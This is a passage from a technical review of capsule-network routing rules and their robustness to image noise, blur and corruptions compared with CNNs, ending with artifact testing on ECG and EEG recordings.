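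Repeated routing mattered much more here than it had on MNIST. Two other groups built their own versions of EM routing, Gritzman and the team behind *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018), and they found the same large drop in errors from one pass to two:

| Passes | Hinton and colleagues | Gritzman | *Fast Dynamic Routing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 13.8% | 70.2% |
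| 2 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 3.9% | – | – |

A network with one pass still uses the spread of the votes to set activations, but it never reassigns a vote. The drop in error from one pass to two is therefore good evidence that reassigning votes helps EM routing, at least on clean images.

It is doubtful that a third pass helps, since both of the other groups got worse results with it. *Fast Dynamic Routing* attributes this to training signals that fade over a longer calculation. Lone-child clusters are another possible cause. Hinton and colleagues themselves show a rare case in which the network mistook a plane for a car on the third pass.

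Hinton and colleagues had reported an error rate of 2.2% for the smaller network that Gritzman used, so he did not fully reproduce their result. They had not released their code, and he found that in several public versions, parents of different types competed for a child but parents at different positions mistakenly did not.

Other design choices also affected the error rate, which rose to 4.5% when Hinton and colleagues replaced the separate activations with each parent's proportion of the votes, and to 5.8% when they trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

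They also tested on NORB, a version of smallNORB with shifted toys and added backgrounds, and got an error rate of 2.6%, against 2.7% for the best earlier system. Most of their lead on smallNORB had disappeared, which one would not expect if routing were especially good at discarding irrelevant material. But they gave no NORB results for different numbers of routing passes, so it is unclear how routing affected the result.

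### Keeping a lone vote from looking like a cluster

*Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Leontidis and Kollias, 2019) dealt with the lone-child problem by treating each parent's mean and spread as uncertain. It starts with a prior, an assumption about the likely mean and spread before any votes arrive, and combines it with the votes. The prior has less influence as a parent receives more votes, so a parent with only one vote stays close to the prior.

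In their experiments the prior had a mean of zero and counted for as much as one vote. If the stray in the example were B's only child, with its vote of 6, their formulas would give B a mean of 3, and a spread of about 2.5 rather than zero. A's five votes also lie some way from zero, so their spread would be about 1.8, which would again make the real cluster the tighter of the two.

The network otherwise handles an outlying vote much as EM routing does. The vote's share for a parent shrinks as that parent's bell curve narrows, and the vote still has to go to some other parent. The network sets activations only after the last pass, so an early mistake about which parents are active does not affect the shares.

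De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two rules in identical networks. Variational Bayes routing modestly reduced the error rate, from 1.97% to 1.6% on smallNORB, from 6.14% to 5.2% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and from 12.26% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the first few convolutional layers with a deeper set cut the CIFAR-10 error rate further, to 7.8%. The layers that detect the parts, which come before routing, therefore mattered more than the choice between these two rules.

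### Routing without comparing the children

Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019), in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, accept that agreement can filter out noisy votes but argue that it may fail when noise is heavy. EM routing assumes that the votes for a parent form a bell curve, but they may not if something, such as an artifact, disturbs many children at once.

Their alternative removes the agreement step. Each child has a second learned matrix, which turns its own pose directly into shares for the parents:

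c(i,j) = softmax(W_route(i) × u(i))ⱼ.

A parent's activation is the average of the shares it receives, weighted by the children's activations. Its pose is a weighted average of the votes, and routing takes only one pass.

Nothing in this procedure identifies an outlying vote. In the example with six equally active children, if all six sent their output to A, A's mean would be 5.5 and would stay there, whereas EM routing brought it down to 5.05. The stray vote shifts the mean less when there are more good votes. A child could also learn to send its output elsewhere when its pose looks abnormal, but only if training included such poses.

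Giving up agreement has another drawback, which a reviewer points out in the reviews of *Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (2019) published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. When a part could belong to several wholes, the network can no longer use the other parts' votes to decide between them. Hinton's circle, which might be an eye or a wheel, would have to be assigned to one in advance or have its vote split between the two.

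This did not hurt the results. Hahn and colleagues put each rule on top of the same 20-layer CNN and measured error rates on CIFAR-10. With two capsule layers, self-routing and dynamic routing both reached 7.86%, about the same as the plain CNN's 7.94%, while EM routing had 12.52%. The reviewer thought this could mean either that agreement is unnecessary or that the usual tests do not require it. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) concluded in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* that five routing algorithms often did worse than assigning shares uniformly or at random.

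### Agreement within one type of capsule

*Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (Zhao and Cheng, 2021) still tests for agreement, but among votes from the same type of child capsule. Each type casts several votes for the same parent, usually between four and eight, by applying different matrices to the same three-by-three patch of capsules. The network calculates the mean and standard deviation (σ) of each group of votes, then averages the groups' means with weights proportional to 1/σ. A group with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore counts five times as much as one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network does this separately for each coordinate, in a single pass.

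If noise makes one vote in a group stand out, the group's spread increases and the whole group loses weight. But the network never compares the groups' means, and the votes in a group can easily be wrong in the same way because they all come from the same patch. Suppose three groups have a mean of 5 and a spread of 0.2, and an artifact gives a fourth group a mean of 9 and a spread of 0.1. The fourth gets 40% of the weight and pulls the parent from 5 to 6.6.

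Zhao and Cheng tested whether the weights mattered by training networks with equal, fixed weights. The error rate of their largest multi-channel network on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.89% to 32.96%. But in this design the weights also replace the step in a CNN that sets negative values to zero, without which stacked layers can do little more than a single layer. Fixing the weights therefore also removes most of the benefit of stacking layers, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the increase in error comes from ignoring agreement.

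### An entropy term

*EADR*, a 2025 paper by Babaei, Pham and colleagues, returns to dynamic routing and adds a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is high when shares are spread evenly and low when a few dominate. On the last pass, the network calculates the entropy H(j) of the shares going to each parent and subtracts a multiple of it from the parent's total:

s(j) = Σᵢ c(i,j) × vote(i,j) − λH(j).

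H(j) is one number for the whole parent, and the network subtracts the same amount from every coordinate of the parent's pose. Babaei and colleagues say that this reduces the contribution of uncertain connections, but an outlying vote keeps the share it had. The subtraction can even lengthen the pose if its coordinates are negative.

The effect is probably small as well. Their algorithm makes the shares going to one parent add up to 1, so in a layer with CapsNet's 1,152 children the entropy would be at most about 7. Training settled on a λ of 0.005, which would shift each coordinate by at most about 0.035.

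Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.73%, compared with 84.22% for dynamic routing. The paper does not report how much the runs varied. It lists variational Bayes routing at 83.80%, but De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had reported the equivalent of 88.8%. Differences in set-up between papers can therefore affect accuracy more than the entropy term does.

### What the robustness tests covered

Apart from adversarial examples, the main robustness test for these rules was recognition from new viewpoints. Hinton and colleagues trained on smallNORB photographs taken from a third of the horizontal angles (azimuths) and tested on the rest, then did the same with camera heights (elevations). To make the comparison fair, they stopped training the capsule network when its error rate on familiar viewpoints matched the CNN's, at 3.7% for azimuth and 4.3% for elevation. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues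 and Zhao and Cheng followed the same procedure. The error rates on new viewpoints were:

| Network | New azimuths | New elevations |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| EM routing | 13.5% | 12.3% |
| Variational Bayes routing | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| Cluster routing | 13.1% | 13.4% |

The EM routing network makes about 30% fewer errors than the CNN, but the two networks differ in nearly every respect, so the result does not show that routing is responsible. Hahn and colleagues gave all their networks the same seven-layer CNN base and changed only the last layers. On new azimuths, the CNN's error rate was 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for EM routing and 19.9% for self-routing. On new elevations, the error rates were 17.7%, 17.5% and 15.9%.

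EM routing's lead had shrunk from 6.5 points to 1.6 for azimuth, and from 5.5 to 0.2 for elevation. Hahn and colleagues may have understated what EM routing can do, because they did not match the networks' performance on familiar viewpoints and their networks routed only once, while the 2018 network routes between three pairs of layers. Self-routing still did at least as well as EM routing without using agreement. In a smaller network with a single convolutional layer, it clearly beat both dynamic and EM routing.

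De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also tested affine transformations. They trained their network on MNIST digits in random positions, and it classified 98.1% of affNIST images correctly, or 96.9% when they stopped training early to match the earlier capsule networks' accuracy on MNIST. *EADR* reports only accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but presents it as evidence of robustness.

None of the papers that introduced these five rules tested them on corrupted images. Hahn and colleagues argue plausibly that clustering breaks down under heavy noise, but they did not test this on such images. The papers also did not check whether EM routing drops stray votes from a noisy photograph as it does in a small calculation.

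One routing rule outside this group was tested on random noise. *Spiking CapsNet* (2021) combines a new routing rule with neurons that communicate in pulses. It tests the network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with Gaussian noise and with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On MNIST, the accuracy of the other methods fell rapidly once salt-and-pepper noise reached 20% to 40%, while the spiking network kept "considerable accuracy" at higher noise levels. Because both the neurons and the routing changed, the result cannot be attributed to the routing rule alone.

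## Do capsule networks classify better when images are noisy, blurred or compressed?

Test results are mixed. In 2018 a capsule network held up better than five well-known CNNs under heavy salt-and-pepper noise, but it was given smaller images, and shrinking an image removes some of the noise. When both types of network classified the same small images of digits, capsule networks usually did no better than CNNs, and they did far worse when the corruption brightened the background.

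### How researchers measure the damage

The simplest way to measure robustness is to train a network on clean images, then plot its accuracy on test images with increasing levels of noise, blur or compression.

Three kinds of noise are standard. Let x be the brightness of a pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let c set the strength. *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on another type of network, gives these formulas for the damaged pixel:

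- Gaussian noise: x + ε, where ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation c.
- Shot noise: k / c, where k is a random count (from a Poisson distribution) with mean c × x. A smaller c means stronger noise.
- Impulse noise: 0 with probability c/2, 1 with probability c/2, and x otherwise.

Noisy pixel values below 0 are set to 0, and those above 1 are set to 1. Gaussian noise resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in separate particles. Impulse noise, called salt-and-pepper noise in greyscale images, can come from faulty bits. The shot-noise formula always leaves a black pixel black, because its expected particle count is zero. Gaussian and impulse noise put specks on the black background that makes up most of an MNIST image.

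To combine many corruptions into one score, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. For network f and one type of corruption, the corruption error is

CE(f) = Σₛ E(f, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s),

where E is the error rate and s runs over five levels of severity. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this figure over 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. The division stops a difficult corruption such as fog from dominating the average.

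A network can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative version therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative CE(f) = Σₛ [E(f, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

A network can do better than AlexNet on mCE but worse on relative mCE. On ImageNet-C, a damaged version of the large photograph collection ImageNet, the 50-layer CNN ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on the damaged photographs, but its accuracy fell slightly more than AlexNet's when the photographs were damaged.

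These scores are meant for networks that have not trained on the corruptions in the test. When Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, trained a CNN further on all 31 of their corruptions, its average accuracy on them rose to 98.0%. When they left one corruption out of this training and tested on it, the average rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Researchers hoped that routing would help capsule networks with corruptions they had not trained on.

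### A capsule network against five CNNs

Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) report the most favorable result for capsule networks in *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures*. They compared a capsule network with five popular CNNs (MobileNet, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and Inception v3) on two datasets of their own.

One dataset had 12,000 images of printed digits in 16 fonts, with random colors, sizes and rotations of up to 30 degrees, on backgrounds cut from photographs. The other had 6,899 photographs in eight classes: airplanes, cars, cats, dogs, flowers, fruit, motorbikes and people. The capsule network had two ordinary convolutional layers, a child-capsule layer and a layer with one capsule per class. All the networks trained on undamaged images.

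| Damage | Range | How the capsule network did |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, identical in the three color channels | Increasing variance | Lost little accuracy |
| Gaussian noise, separate in each channel | Increasing variance | Lost little accuracy |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0% to 100% of pixels | Led all five CNNs from 20%, and held up until 80% |
| Motion blur | 1 to 31 pixels wide | Beat MobileNet, Inception v3 and ResNet50 |
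| Gaussian blur | Filters 3 to 51 pixels wide | Beat MobileNet, Inception v3 and ResNet50 |
| JPEG compression | Quality 30 down to 0 | Did well even near 0, as did the VGG networks and Inception v3 |

The salt-and-pepper result is the most striking. The capsule network was slightly less accurate than the others on clean images, but it overtook them because its accuracy fell less when noise was added. It kept its lead over a wide range of noise levels on two quite different sets of images.

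### Routing made little difference

Roy and colleagues tested two versions of their capsule network. The first used only the margin loss and a single routing pass, so it did no selective routing. The second used three passes and added the reconstruction loss.

Turning routing off made no significant difference to accuracy under any of the six kinds of damage. The version with three routing passes did slightly better in most cases, but not under additive noise, where stray votes ought to be most common. If routing had been filtering out the noise, turning it off should have lowered accuracy a lot.

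Even the slight advantage may not come from routing, because the reconstruction loss changed at the same time. *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks* (2020) varied the two separately on digits and found that routing without the reconstruction loss did not necessarily help. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021), the best-known study of CapsNet's components, examined affine transformations, overlapping digits and what the capsules represent, but not noise.

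### Was it the small number of layers?

Roy and colleagues offered another explanation, that their capsule network was robust partly because it was shallow. They built a deeper one, V-CapsNet, by putting capsules on top of most of VGG19's convolutional layers. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 99.83%, about six percentage points higher than the basic capsule network's, but it was less robust to almost every kind of image damage.

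They then measured how much the output of each network's last convolutional layer changed when they damaged the image. It changed much more slowly in the basic network. This layer comes before any capsules, so routing did not make its output stable.

V-CapsNet also took larger images than the basic network, 256 pixels wide rather than 104, so we can't tell whether its extra layers or the larger images made it fragile.

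Comparing V-CapsNet with VGG19 itself is more useful. Both took 256-pixel images, and most of their convolutional layers had the same design, but V-CapsNet ended in capsules and VGG19 in ordinary layers. The capsules did not help, as V-CapsNet was more sensitive than VGG19. The comparison isn't perfect, since V-CapsNet had 15.7 million trainable parameters and VGG19 had 54.6 million, but it is the closest the paper comes to swapping capsules into a CNN.

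Results on larger collections of photographs also count against a general rule that shallow networks handle damaged images better. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-18 had an mCE of 84.7% against 76.7% for the deeper ResNet-50, and VGG-11 had 93.5% against 88.9% for the deeper VGG-19. In an earlier version of that paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) also tested compact networks and found them slightly less robust than larger ones of similar accuracy. Shallowness might still have helped in Roy and colleagues' experiment, since compact networks are not necessarily shallow and mCE tends to be lower for networks that are more accurate on clean images.

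Even the ranking of the CNNs depends on the test. Roy and colleagues found the VGG networks more robust to Gaussian noise than the other CNNs. But on ImageNet-C, VGG-19 did worse than ResNet-50 on the three kinds of noise, with corruption errors of 89% to 95% compared with 80% to 83%.

### A blur filter gives similar protection

Roy and colleagues also found a much simpler way to protect a CNN. They put a fixed filter in front of it that replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it, followed by a trainable filter of the same size. For VGG19, each average covered 23 by 23 pixels. The fixed filter was in place throughout training, so the network learned to classify blurred images.

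With a 23-by-23 averaging filter, VGG19 lost 6 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gained up to 68 points under colored Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise. The filter helps because averaging n independent random errors divides their standard deviation by √n. A 23-by-23 square contains 529 pixels, so independent noise becomes 23 times weaker. The digit or animal stays visible because its neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

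With the filter, V-CapsNet was in most cases about as accurate as VGG19 on clean images and about as robust as the basic capsule network. An averaging step that does not model parts and wholes was therefore enough to remove most of V-CapsNet's fragility.

### The capsule network saw smaller images

The basic capsule network may have had its own averaging step, because Roy and colleagues resized each image to fit the network after damaging it. The capsule network took images 104 pixels wide, while the CNNs took images between 224 and 299 pixels wide.

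Shrinking an image usually involves averaging pixels. Averaging each two-by-two block into one pixel halves the standard deviation of independent noise. If a program shrinks a 256-pixel-wide image to 104 pixels, each new pixel covers about six old ones, which reduces the noise to about 41% of its original strength. At 224 pixels, each new pixel covers only about 1.3 old ones, and 88% of the noise remains. Enlarging the image to 299 pixels averages away little of the noise.

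Salt-and-pepper noise, the capsule network's best result, suits this explanation well. With a fraction d of the pixels replaced, the average over many pixels of brightness x is

(1 − d) × x + d/2.

At a density of 80%, the average picture is therefore a faded copy of the original with a fifth of its contrast. Specks obscure this copy at full size, but it becomes clearer as we shrink the image.

This explanation is an inference that Roy and colleagues did not test. It depends on the original image sizes and the resizing method, and they report neither. Font sizes of up to 240 for the digits suggest that the images were a few hundred pixels wide. However, some resizing methods sample a few pixels instead of averaging them all, which would remove less noise. A fair test would give every network the same 104-pixel images.

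The CNNs also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while the capsule network started from scratch. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Training on many more photographs might make a CNN's filters more reliable, or it might make them depend on fine textures that noise destroys.

### The same digits for every network

Mu and Gilmer avoided the resizing problem by using MNIST, where every image is already the same size. They applied 15 corruptions to the test images, each at one severity. (*RECAP* used a different list.) They compared a simple CNN with a capsule network that Frosst, Sabour and Hinton had published in 2018. These are some of the error rates:

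| Corruption | Simple CNN | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Shot noise | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Impulse noise | 4.8% | 14.6% |
| Glass blur | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Motion blur | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Dotted line | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Zigzag line | 8.2% | 16.2% |
| Stripe | 8.5% | 69.7% |
| Brightness | 2.7% | 80.3% |
| Fog | 8.3% | 83.7% |

The capsule network made three times as many errors as the CNN under impulse noise, the kind of noise it had handled best in Roy and colleagues' experiment. It was also slightly worse under both kinds of blur. Mu and Gilmer had tuned the severity of the corruptions to expose the weaknesses of CNNs, so the test did not favor the CNN.

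Over all 15 corruptions, the capsule network's average error rate was 23.9%, against 9.3% for the CNN. But nearly all of that gap comes from stripe, brightness and fog. Over the other 12, which include four affine transformations, the averages are 10.3% and 10.0%. The capsule network's relative mCE, with the simple CNN as the baseline, was 531%, and brightness alone accounts for just over half of that. This is because the formula divides by the CNN's loss of accuracy, which was only 1.9 points on brightened images. The score is therefore not evidence that the capsule network is five times as fragile in general.

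The capsule network did worse than the CNN on impulse noise, extra lines, stripes, fog and brightness, all of which add light where a clean MNIST image is black. The two did equally well on shot noise, which leaves black pixels unchanged. One exception to this pattern is spatter, which covers small areas with splotches. The capsule network did slightly better on it.

This is roughly the opposite of what the coincidence-filtering argument implies. If routing discards parts that don't belong, a few bright specks or a stray line should hurt a capsule network less than a CNN. A likely explanation is that capsule networks tend to account for everything in the image, as Sabour and colleagues described. On a black background, most child capsules detect nothing, but in fog every one receives unfamiliar input and votes. Mu and Gilmer did not test this explanation. Three CNNs trained to resist adversarial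 examples also failed badly on brightened digits, so capsules are not the only cause of such failures.

### A second comparison, from Hinton's group

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, got similar results with better-matched networks. Sabour and Hinton were among the co-authors, so the result does not come from critics of capsules. They compared CapsNet with two CNNs that had the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on clean digits. All three networks also had a decoder that redrew the input. In one CNN, the decoder worked only from neurons assigned to the predicted class, as in CapsNet, and in the other it worked from the whole last hidden layer. The error rates on damaged MNIST digits included:

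| Corruption | CapsNet | CNN, drawing from predicted class | CNN, drawing from whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| JPEG compression | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Frost | 70.6% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| Fog | 83.7% | 66.0% | 65.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% |

CapsNet had the highest error rate of the three models on ten of the 17 corruptions, and the lowest on only three: shear, an edge-drawing filter and zigzag lines. The zigzag result differs from Mu and Gilmer's, so CapsNet's weakness with stray lines is less certain than its weakness with fog.

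Qin and colleagues were more interested in detecting abnormal images than in classifying them. Their system compares the input with the decoder's reconstruction and flags the image if the two differ by more than a threshold, which they set so that it flags 5% of clean images. CapsNet misclassified 92.0% of the low-contrast digits, but the system flagged nearly all of these errors. The two CNNs made unflagged errors on 32.6% and 49.4% of the same images. Under Gaussian noise, the unflagged error rate was 0.0% for all three networks. Under Gaussian blur, it was 4.1% for CapsNet and 4.2% and 6.4% for the two CNNs.

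A warning is useful if someone can inspect the image or take it again. But these figures count only the wrong answers that the check misses, not the right answers it rejects. If the decoder draws smooth digits, its output will differ from a noisy input even when the network has recognised the digit correctly. The check may therefore be detecting noise rather than mistakes, and if so would reject many noisy images that the network had classified correctly.

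### Ordinary CapsNet in the spiking experiment

*Spiking CapsNet*, a 2021 paper on a network whose neurons communicate in pulses, compared its two spiking networks with LeNet, an early CNN, and an ordinary CapsNet. It plots the results for LeNet and CapsNet as curves and gives exact figures only for the spiking networks. According to the paper, the accuracy of both CapsNet and LeNet dropped rapidly on MNIST between 20% and 40% salt-and-pepper noise, and both hardly worked on Fashion-MNIST beyond 30%.

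An ordinary CapsNet's accuracy collapsed on 28-pixel digits at noise levels where Roy and colleagues' capsule network still outperformed every CNN tested. This fits the idea that shrinking larger images had removed much of the noise, although the datasets and networks also differed.

The two spiking networks had the same capsules and the same routing rule. One took the length of each class capsule's vector as the score for that class, and the other passed the capsules' outputs through an extra layer of learned weights. Their accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise was:

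| Pixels replaced | MNIST, vector length | MNIST, extra layer | Fashion-MNIST, vector length | Fashion-MNIST, extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| 20% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 77.6% | 68.0% |
| 40% | 63.3% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% |
| 70% | 28.9% | 20.7% | 32.7% | 16.3% |

The version with the extra layer was better on clean images but much worse on noisy ones. At 40% noise on Fashion-MNIST, it trailed by 24 points, even though both versions used the same routing rule. Gaussian noise produced the same pattern. At a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 64.3% with vector lengths and 39.0% with the extra layer. The step that turns capsules into an answer can therefore greatly affect robustness, which is easy to miss when comparing whole networks.

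### Noise added inside the network

Noise in an image reaches the convolutional filters first, so the filters could be the cause of a poor result. In *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration*, Adeyemo, Khalid and colleagues (2021) trained CapsNet and three CNNs on MNIST. They then added Gaussian noise to 25%, 50% or 75% of the output values of one layer at a time, rather than to the image. They were studying sabotage in systems that divide a network among several devices, but the noise was random.

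Adeyemo and colleagues concluded that CapsNet and three CNNs performed similarly overall. With noise in 75% of the first layer's output, CapsNet's accuracy was 92.3%, while the CNNs scored between 96.7% and 99%. With the same amount of noise in its child-capsule layer, CapsNet scored 93.4%. A CNN with as many parameters as CapsNet fell to 40% with noise in its last convolutional layer. With noise in the last pooling layer, LeNet fell to 50%, but a small VGG network scored 99%.

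The child-capsule result is perhaps the best evidence that the upper part of CapsNet can tolerate random errors. It doesn't show that agreement is responsible, since each parent adds up votes from 1,152 children and independent errors partly cancel in any large sum. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with a single routing pass. Adeyemo and colleagues used noise of the same strength in every layer, regardless of how large that layer's values usually are, so the accuracies for different layers are only roughly comparable.

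*ReD-CaNe* (2019) injected noise into individual operations inside capsule networks to find which could run on cheaper, less exact hardware. The routing operations (the softmax and the score updates) tolerated more noise than the others. *ReD-CaNe* attributes this to routing, which keeps recalculating the coupling coefficients and so adapts to the noise.

Noise in the coupling coefficients may also do little harm because small changes in them barely affect a network's answers, whether or not routing corrects the noise. In the trained networks that Zhao and colleagues examined, most of these coefficients stayed close to their starting value of 0.1. The result also concerns errors in the routing calculation, and a network could tolerate those without being any better at handling a noisy photograph.

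### Larger photographs, sound and newer designs

The evidence against capsule networks is limited because it comes mainly from tiny images of digits. In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that robustness on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Their 2019 benchmark includes CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Tests on it would at least cover color photographs with real backgrounds, but capsule results are hard to find.

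*Improving performance and inference on audio classification tasks using capsule networks* (Jain, 2019) reported significant improvements over strong baseline networks on seven audio datasets. Better accuracy on a set of recordings does not show how quickly a network gets worse as background noise increases. Measuring that would require testing it on the same recordings at several noise levels.

Later designers of capsule networks have treated noise as an unsolved problem. Amira, Xu and colleagues wrote in *weighted capsule routing via a fuzzy gaussian model* that CapsNet "still struggles with backgrounds and the presence of noise" and proposed a new routing rule. *AlexCapsNet*, by Bao, Jin and Xu, proposes a network specifically for images with background noise. *MSPCaps* (2025) routes between capsules that describe the image at several scales and keeps the pairs that agree most. Its abstract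 claims "superior robustness" and higher classification accuracy than other methods, but higher accuracy doesn't show that a network loses less accuracy when image quality drops.

Agreement may still be useful in another form. *GASPnet* (2025) describes a network without capsules. Each unit has a strength and a phase, or position in a repeating cycle, and agreement between units brings their phases into step. This network and an ordinary one with the same number of parameters were both trained only on clean images. They did about equally well on clean and slightly noisy images, but *GASPnet* was significantly more accurate at high levels of both Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise.

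Its accuracy also rose over successive time steps and passed the ordinary network's only after a few of them, as one would expect if repeated agreement were causing the improvement. Roy and colleagues looked for a similar benefit from extra routing passes in their capsule network but found none under additive noise.

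## Do capsule networks help with medical signals and other real measurements?

Capsule networks have scored well on brain, heart and vibration recordings. Most of these experiments used data that happened to be noisy, but hardly any measured how much noise or artifacts reduced accuracy.

### Why artifacts are harder to reject than random noise

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A blink produces a much larger voltage that reaches many electrodes at once, and a clenched jaw adds rapid muscle activity. *Traditional Machine Learning Outperforms EEGNet for Consumer-Grade EEG Emotion Recognition* (Paredes Ocaranza, Yun and Paredes Ocaranza, 2025) lists other sources of noise in consumer headsets, including head movement, uneven electrode contact and interference from electrical equipment.

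An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. According to *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* (2025), the main ECG artifacts are muscle activity, electrode movement and baseline wander, a slow drift caused by breathing or exercise. Ultrasound images have speckle, a grain that forms when echoes from tiny structures interfere with each other. Repeated scans from the same position produce the same grain, so averaging them doesn't remove it.

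Averaging also works badly on artifacts within a network. Suppose the errors in N votes each have a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The standard deviation of the average error is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With CapsNet's 1,152 child capsules, the remaining error is 0.03σ if the correlation ρ is 0 and 0.32σ if ρ is 0.1. This weak correlation makes the error about 11 times as large, and adding capsules would barely reduce it.

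Routing may not remove the rest, because votes disturbed by the same blink may agree with one another.

### What a proper artifact test looks like

Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, ran a good test on ordinary CNNs. They took ECGs from 2,678 people, either healthy or with one of two abnormalities, and filtered out as much noise as they could. They then added real recordings of baseline wander, electrode movement and motion, separately and together. They scaled the combined artifact so that the heart signal had about three to ten times the artifact's power.

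Venton and colleagues turned the ECGs into two kinds of image, one based on frequency and the other on the shape of the heartbeat. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For a CNN trained on clean recordings, baseline wander lowered the score by less than 0.04. The other artifacts lowered it by about 0.1 for the frequency images and about 0.2 for the shape images. When the CNN was trained and tested on recordings with the combined artifact, it scored 0.77 for the frequency images and 0.65 for the shape images, close to the 0.79 and 0.70 it scored when trained and tested on clean recordings. Each person contributed one recording, so nobody appeared in both the training and test data.

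*Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* (2023) tests models at seven noise strengths. It measures performance with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. With electrode movement added, the standard model scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and a model adapted to noise in training scored between 0.86 and 0.89.

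Researchers can also test robustness using artifacts already in their data. In *Outcome Prediction of Postanoxic Coma*, Pham, Keijzer and colleagues (2022) used EEGs to predict recovery in 871 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Their software had rejected 17% of the five-minute segments because of artifacts, so they turned the rejection off and measured performance again. They also added random noise and set up to three channels to zero. A CNN's performance fell less than that of two simpler statistical models. But the CNN may have had an advantage because its usual input included channels with artifacts, which the software removed for the other models.

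Paredes Ocaranza and colleagues found the opposite. EEGNet, a small CNN designed for EEG, lost 17% of its performance under noise typical of consumer headsets, while a classifier using hand-designed features lost less than 1%. The type of model is evidently a poor guide to its robustness, so capsule networks need tests of their own. A convincing one would include:

- recorded artifacts at several known strengths;
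- a CNN of similar size, with the same input and as much tuning;
- the loss of accuracy from clean to disturbed data for both networks;
- test data from people or machines that are absent from the training data;
- a copy of the capsule network with a single routing pass, to check whether agreement contributes.

*From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) reports that few studies of wearable heart monitors count false alarms in healthy people going about everyday activities.

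### Heart recordings

*Capsule Neural Networks as Noise Stabilizer for Time Series Data* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test. Kim and colleagues trained a capsule network and a CNN of the "same spec" to recognise five types of heartbeat, then disturbed the ECGs with an offset, which moved the whole signal up or down, a drift, which moved it gradually, and a lag, which shifted it in time. The capsule network scored 98.7% with the offset and between 94.8% and 97.5% in the harder conditions. The researchers concluded that capsule networks act as "noise stabilizers".

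Kim and colleagues' results don't establish that the capsule network is more robust to disturbance than the CNN. It was more accurate on undisturbed recordings, with 98.22% against 94.17%, so it could have stayed ahead under disturbance while losing as much accuracy as the CNN. The two losses are hard to compare because the paper plots the CNN's results under disturbance but does not list them. The capsule network also did slightly better with the offset than without it, so that disturbance was probably too mild to test robustness well.

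Offsets and lags shift a heartbeat without changing its shape. This makes them more like affine transformations, where the case for capsules is strongest, than like the noise from muscle activity or a loose electrode. Kim and colleagues also do not report using different patients for training and testing.

Even on clean recordings, the capsule network may have led mainly because this particular CNN was weak. *TimeCaps* (2019), an earlier capsule network for ECGs, performed only "on par" with the leading methods of its time.

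### Brain recordings

Ha and Jeong (2019), in *Motor Imagery EEG Classification Using Capsule Networks*, tried to tell from an EEG whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand. They used recordings of nine people with three electrodes each, and turned every two-second segment into a small image of frequency against time. The capsule network averaged 78.44% accuracy, compared with 76.36% for EEGNet, the best CNN, and 74.99% for a CNN given the same images.

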